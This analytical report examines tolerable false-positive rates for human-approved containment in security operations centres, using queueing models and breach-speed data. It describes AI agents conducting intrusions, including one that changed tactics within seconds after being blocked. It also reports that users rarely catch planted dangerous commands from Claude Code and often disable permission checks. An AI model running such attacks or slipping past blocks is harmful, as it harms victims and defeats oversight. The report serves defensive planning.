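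A filter that misses 5% of real alerts on average can also miss an unacceptable share of one kind. If it misses alerts at random, the chance that it misses all three alerts from an attack is only about 1 in 8,000. If it always dismisses one kind of attack, it will miss every alert from that attack, and an attacker who discovers the gap can use it repeatedly. On a ward, missing 5% of the alarms for a stopped heart would be harmful, even if missing the same share of alarms for brief dips in oxygen might not be. Hospitals and SOCs therefore need to measure the miss rate separately for each kind of danger.

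Measuring that rate takes deliberate effort, because people rarely look at the alarms a filter removes. In this example, an analyst would have to read roughly 1,800 removed alerts to find one true alert. Planting simulated attacks among the alerts is quicker, but it tests only the kinds of attack someone thought to simulate.

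## How many false positives human approval of defense could tolerate

Suppose software detects an attack and proposes to contain it, perhaps by isolating a computer, but must wait for a person to approve. More false positives mean more proposals to check, so the staff may run out of time, an intruder may do damage while a proposal waits, or the staff may start making worse decisions. Each problem sets its own limit on the false-positive rate. Ndichu and colleagues mention work by Shah and others that formalizes a similar trade-off between throughput, quality and cost.

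### One analyst and a million events a day

The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- The system monitors 1,000,000 events a day. Twenty are malicious, and it detects all of them.
- Every alert needs its own decision.
- One analyst is always on duty, which takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks.
- A check takes ten minutes on average.
- The analyst spends 70% of the time on checks (the occupancy) and the rest on breaks, handovers and other work.
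- Alerts arrive at random times, and the analyst takes them in order of arrival.

The share of malicious events comes from Axelsson, who had 20 malicious records in a million and assumed they belonged to two intrusions. A system that grouped the records perfectly by intrusion would need two decisions instead of 20. The median time per alert in the exercise by Kersten and others was ten minutes.

An analyst who worked all 1,440 minutes of a day without pausing could make 144 ten-minute checks. At 70% occupancy, the analyst could make about 100. Twenty of those alerts are true, so about 80 may be false, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%. Across a million benign events a day, 80 false alerts is a false-positive rate of 8 in 100,000.

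*Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rough estimate, based on experience, that a ten-person team can process about 300 alerts a day. That is 30 per person, or 90 for a post staffed around the clock by three people in shifts.

The time limit can be much stricter. In the simplest model of a queue, in which the length of a check also varies at random, the mean time from alert to decision is

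check time / (1 − occupancy)

At 70% occupancy, a case takes an average of 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 minutes, including 23 minutes of waiting. The analyst decides about 36% of cases within 15 minutes, but 5% take more than 100 minutes.

If the mean response time, including the check, is to stay within 15 minutes, the analyst can be busy at most a third of the time. That allows 48 checks a day, of which 28 can be false alarms, and the tolerable false-positive rate falls to 2.8 in 100,000. A five-minute limit cannot be met at any false-positive rate, because the check alone takes ten minutes.

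Delays grow quickly when the analyst is nearly always busy. At 90% occupancy, the analyst has time for about 110 false alarms a day instead of 80, but the mean time to a decision triples to 100 minutes. A manager who counted only completed checks would think the analyst was coping well.

Real delays can be shorter or longer than in the model. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the mean time at 70% occupancy would fall from 33 minutes to 22. But attacks tend to produce alerts in bursts, which lengthen the queue. The database break-in at the supercomputing center set off 1,101 alerts, and one analyst spending ten minutes on each would have to work nonstop for more than a week to check them all.

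### Faster checks, more analysts and a better order

The table varies the check time and the number of analysts on duty, who share one queue. With a million events a day, ten daily false alarms correspond to a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Most of the counts are rounded.

| Check time | Analysts on duty | False alarms a day at 70% occupancy | Mean time to decision at 70% occupancy | False alarms a day if the mean must be 15 minutes |
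|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 480 | 7 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 180 | 17 minutes | 170 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 80 | 33 minutes | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 180 | 20 minutes | 150 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 280 | 15 minutes | 280 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 14 | 100 minutes | Impossible |

A second analyst raises the number of false alarms compatible with a 15-minute mean from 28 to about 150. This is partly because a new alert has to wait only if both analysts are busy. Also, the true alerts take up 20 of the 48 checks that one analyst can make while keeping to that mean, but only 20 of the 166 that two can make. Adding more analysts can't bring the mean below the length of a single check.

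Shortening the check increases capacity and reduces delay, but may also lower the quality of the check. Most of the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested considered roughly five minutes per case too short. Software that gathers the evidence in advance could save time without the same loss of quality, provided the analyst still looks at the evidence.

Reordering the queue costs less than hiring. Suppose a scoring system marks 30 of the 100 daily alerts as urgent, including 18 of the 20 true ones, and the analyst always takes urgent alerts first. The mean time falls from 33 minutes to 19 for urgent alerts and rises to 40 for the others. If the analyst also interrupts routine checks whenever an urgent alert arrives, the means are 13 and 42 minutes. In both cases, the two true alerts in the routine group wait longer on average than before.

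In that last arrangement, the delay for urgent alerts depends only on how many alerts are urgent, so routine false alarms don't add to it. The false-positive rate that matters for speed is then the rate at which harmless events are classed as urgent, which might be a small fraction of the overall rate.

But the score must be available immediately, and the urgent group must stay small. The best ranking that Uetz and colleagues tested had to wait for half an hour of later alerts, which is longer than the time saved here. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority because a second group of attackers may follow within seconds. This is reasonable for a single alert, but a team that does it for every routine alert no longer has a priority order.

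### How often the decision must be right

The capacity limit hardly depends on how common attacks are. With two true alerts a day instead of 20, the analyst could check 98 false ones, and the tolerable false-positive rate would rise from 8 to almost 10 in 100,000. But the PPV would fall from 20% to 2%. With one real attack every six months or so, as at the supercomputing center, the analyst would check roughly 19,000 false alarms for each attack.

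By contrast, a limit based on PPV allows fewer false alarms when there are fewer true alerts. If at least one alert in ten must be true, the example allows 180 false alarms a day with 20 true alerts but only 18 with two. This limit can therefore be stricter than the limit on staff time when the danger is rare.

There is little evidence on where to set the limit on false positives. In the chemical plant experiments, students mostly kept checking alarms when only 10% were real (a PPV of 10%), until they had extra work. No experiment has tested a PPV of 2%. Axelsson guessed that nobody would care about the alarm at that level, but it would also be a guess to say that professional duty keeps people attentive.

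Even attentive people make mistakes. In the harder condition of Layman and Roden's experiment, where 86% of alerts were false, the analysts, most of them students, escalated about 69% of true alerts and 23% of false ones. An approver with the same rates would approve about 14 of the 20 justified containments in the example and 18 of the 80 mistaken ones. More than half of the approved actions would isolate harmless machines, and six attacks would continue. Experienced analysts may do better.

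### How fast intruders spread

The usual measure of the time limit is breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and investigates breaches, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In the Capita case, the British regulator cited a figure of 1 hour and 58 minutes, which CrowdStrike published in 2018.

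A mean decision time of 33 minutes is slightly too long to stop the average criminal intruder. Suppose every intruder spreads after exactly 29 minutes and the alert sounds at the moment of entry. The analyst in the example decides 58% of cases in time. Because the analyst approves 69% of true alerts, only about eight of the 20 attacks are contained in time. Both assumptions favor the defender, because some intruders are much faster than average and detection takes time.

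People often quote other figures alongside breakout time, but those figures measure different things. Kutscher reports on investigations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes individual attacker groups. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) collects figures from several companies, and *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one from the software company Elastic.

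| Who measured it | What the time covers | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to second machine, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Mandiant | First access to hand-off to another criminal group, median | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Columbus |
| CrowdStrike | Account takeover to data theft, one group | Under 5 minutes | CrowdStrike |
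| Elastic | Login with stolen credentials, average | 8 minutes | Pogorelec |

The hand-off figure is the easiest to misread because it shows how soon the second group could start, which may be well before it does anything harmful. It fell from more than eight hours in 2022, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Google Cloud (2026) uses the figure to argue that human-speed triage is obsolete, but Google sells the automated alternative. The median intruder in Kutscher's investigations had been inside for 14 days when someone noticed. In many of those cases, a decision within half an hour of an early alert would have been soon enough.

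The theft in under five minutes is more worrying for an approval system, because a ten-minute check will come too late even if the analyst starts at once. The group, which CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider, phones employees, tricks them into giving up their accounts, and takes data from online services. It never has to move to a second machine, so breakout time doesn't apply to it.

### Attacks run by AI

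In 2026, several companies described attacks in which AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, did much of the work. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike traced one such attack in Argentina, where an attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organizations. A "supervisor" agent chose each task and an "executor" agent performed it. After a security control blocked the first attempt in one network, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls network access.

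Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. At that rate, an agent can issue 250 commands during one ten-minute check and more than 800 during the mean decision time in the example. Amazon observed an agent completing a whole attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, although this was on a decoy system where nobody was trying to stop it.

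In September, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a criminal's system of cooperating agents. Microsoft's annual review found that AI had cut the time attackers need to steal data and spread through a network from days to minutes (Coker, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, 2026). Microsoft and Meyers both saw faster and more numerous attacks, but no new methods. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found agents using standard tools and leaving distinct traces. Existing defenses may therefore well detect these agents, but it is difficult to act on the detection quickly enough.

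These attacks were still a minority in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Rapid7 says that human operators drove most of the attacks it tracked, and *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that 8% of Rapid7's incidents involved AI. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) also concludes that AI has not fundamentally changed practical defense. The 8% figure could be too low, since a victim often can't tell whether a person or a program typed a command. CrowdStrike identified the agents in its four cases only because the attackers had left their tools exposed online. Its threat hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

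CrowdStrike is abandoning breakout time as a measure, though its executives haven't agreed on a replacement. The company had a rule based on breakout time, which was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten, and fix it within 60. Meyers called that rule "kind of dead" after the average breakout time fell to 48 minutes in 2024.

Organizations may lose far more time before anyone begins a check. In September 2026, AI agents ran most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. According to Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person. A lower false-positive rate would have saved very little of that time.

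### Approving everything

The danger discussed so far is that people respond too slowly or not at all. People who must answer every request can also fail by approving all of them. The best data on this come from AI coding agents, because they ask for permission so often.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

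An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove that users are careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asks before every file change and shell command, and most of these are probably routine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects nine of them and 21 harmless ones approves 97%. So does a user who rejects 30 requests at random, and that user will usually catch none of the dangerous ones. The real users who approve 97% of requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

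Anthropic got better evidence from a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like fatigue or habit. But destructive commands in the test environment could not harm the testers' own files, so people may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also sells the automated check and does not say how many safe commands it would have blocked in the same test.

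Combining the two safeguards would have added little protection. The automated check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring human approval for every command that passed the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users also avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These choices stay in effect after the annoyance that led to them has passed, as exclusions in detection rules do.

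In a SOC, how to interpret an analyst's approval rate depends on the detector's accuracy. If only 20% of the proposed defensive actions are justified, an analyst who approves 97% is almost certainly not checking them. If 97% are justified, a perfect analyst would approve 97%, but an analyst who never reads the proposals might too. A more accurate detector therefore makes it harder to tell from the log whether the analyst's review adds anything.

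The team could estimate how often it approves mistakes by planting false proposals among the real ones. One a day would make up about 1% of the checks in the example. If the team rejected all 50 planted over 50 days, it would probably approve fewer than 6% of false proposals, at least of those like the planted ones.

### Approval, veto and authority in advance

An organization can ask for approval before each action, or let software contain the threat at once and have a person review it afterward. With the accuracy figures from Layman and Roden's experiment, the two arrangements compare as follows over a day:

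| | Approval first | Containment first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained before the analyst decides | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless machines isolated before the analyst decides | 0 | 80 |
| Attacks contained after the decision | 14 | 14 |
| Harmless machines isolated after the decision | 18 | 18 |

The last two rows are the same because an equally accurate analyst makes the same mistakes under both arrangements. The arrangements differ only in the 33 minutes or so before the analyst decides. Waiting for approval leaves the 20 intruders free for a total of 11 hours, while containment first isolates the 80 harmless machines for a total of 44 hours. Containment first is better if an hour of freedom for an intruder does more than four times as much harm as an hour's isolation of a harmless machine. That threshold is the number of false alarms per true one, so at a PPV of 1% the intruder's hour would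 have to do more than 99 times as much harm.

On an office laptop, an intruder with an hour of access would probably do far more harm than the owner would suffer from losing the laptop for four hours. The case for requiring human approval before isolating a machine is strongest where isolation itself can injure someone. If a SOC wrongly isolated the server that relays monitor alarms to nurses' phones, a nurse in another room might not learn that a child had stopped breathing. Reconnecting the server takes moments but would not undo the harm. An intruder on the same server could also injure patients, so the hospital has to compare the two risks, preferably before an attack and with advice from clinical staff.

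A veto depends on people almost as much as approval does. Above 80 false alarms a day, the analyst in the example can no longer review isolations promptly, and harmless machines stay offline for longer and longer. At night or when nobody answers, an attack continues if containment needs approval first, while a machine stays isolated if the software contains it first. The table is also based on the assumption that analysts judge equally well when the software has already acted. They may instead defer to it, much as Bono's analysts deferred to an AI's wrong verdicts.

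The third arrangement is for the organization to decide in advance which actions the software or the analyst on duty may take without asking anyone, and under what conditions. Neely (2026), in *Hours, not weeks (McKinsey & Company)*, summarizes a McKinsey article that recommends preauthorized response plans and one decision-maker who can override normal procedures, though Neely took these recommendations from a secondary summary. In one of the article's cases, a critical flaw stayed open for 11 days because no team had the authority to override a freeze on changes. Neely adds that people should agree ahead of time on who may take a system offline at 2 a.m.

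The actions best suited to running without prior approval are reversible and do little harm when mistaken, such as blocking one outside address, ending a login session or asking a user to log in again. If such actions handled 60 of the 100 daily alerts in the example, the analyst would have 40 left, and the mean time to a decision would fall from 33 minutes to 14. Ending the session may also be the only one of these responses fast enough to stop a theft that takes five minutes.

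The rule for acting without a check gives a different threshold for each action. A forced login that does one hundredth as much harm as a missed attack would be worthwhile once the probability of an attack reaches about 1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the rule to alert escalation, but tests it on recorded network data with simulated decisions, not with analysts.

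Even reversible actions can do damage if there are many of them. An intruder who learns what triggers a block could set it off on purpose to lock out the people responding to the attack. An hourly cap on automatic actions, with a person deciding once the cap is reached, would limit this. Claude Code's automated check similarly goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

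How much to automate depends on how often the software is right, and published accuracy figures are a poor guide. Wu and colleagues note that research detectors exceed 99% accuracy while SOCs still receive more alerts than they can read. If 20 of a million daily events are malicious, a detector that is right 99% of the time could raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Wu and colleagues' own system identifies connections within an attack that an analyst might cut, which could allow a narrower response than isolating the whole machine. They describe its output as guidance for analysts rather than a policy for automatic blocking.

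CrowdStrike says its threat hunters reduce 7 trillion events a day to 14 million leads and then to 36,000 customer alerts a year, or about 100 alerts a day across all its customers. The figures show that heavy filtering can reduce alerts to a number people could check. The company calls these alerts "high-fidelity", but that description is not a measured PPV. Before letting such a product isolate machines, a buyer needs to know how many of its past isolations were wrong, both overall and on systems like the buyer's own.

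### Tolerable rates under different conditions

No study has found a single false-positive rate or PPV at which human approval stops working in every setting. The table shows how many false positives per 100,000 harmless events the worked example allows for one analyst if occupancy never exceeds 70%.

| Required time to decision | Ten-minute checks | Two-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes on average | 7 | 48 |
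| Under 29 minutes in nine cases out of ten | 1 | 48 |
| 5 minutes on average | None | 41 |
| Under 5 minutes in nine cases out of ten | None | 4 |

If each check takes ten minutes, a tolerable false positive rate is between 1 and 8 in 100,000, depending on how many late decisions the organization can accept. If each check takes two minutes, the rate could be as high as 48 in 100,000, but then only 4% of alerts would be true, a lower share than any laboratory experiment on alarm response has tested. An organization that wants at least one alert in ten to be true would have to keep the rate below 18 in 100,000, however fast its checks are.

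These rates assume a million events a day, 20 of them real attacks. A company that records 10 billion events a day would need a false positive rate 10,000 times lower, or 8 in a billion, to give one analyst the same 80 false alarms. A limit on daily false alarms per analyst on duty is therefore easier to apply across SOCs. If each check takes ten minutes, that limit is at most about 80, and lower if the decision is urgent or the attacks come in bursts.

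Human approval is most defensible when an intruder needs hours to do damage, a person can check the alert quickly and conclusively, and a mistaken containment could do serious harm. If the damage takes less time than the check, approval will come too late even with fewer false positives, so the organization has to authorize some action in advance or accept the loss.
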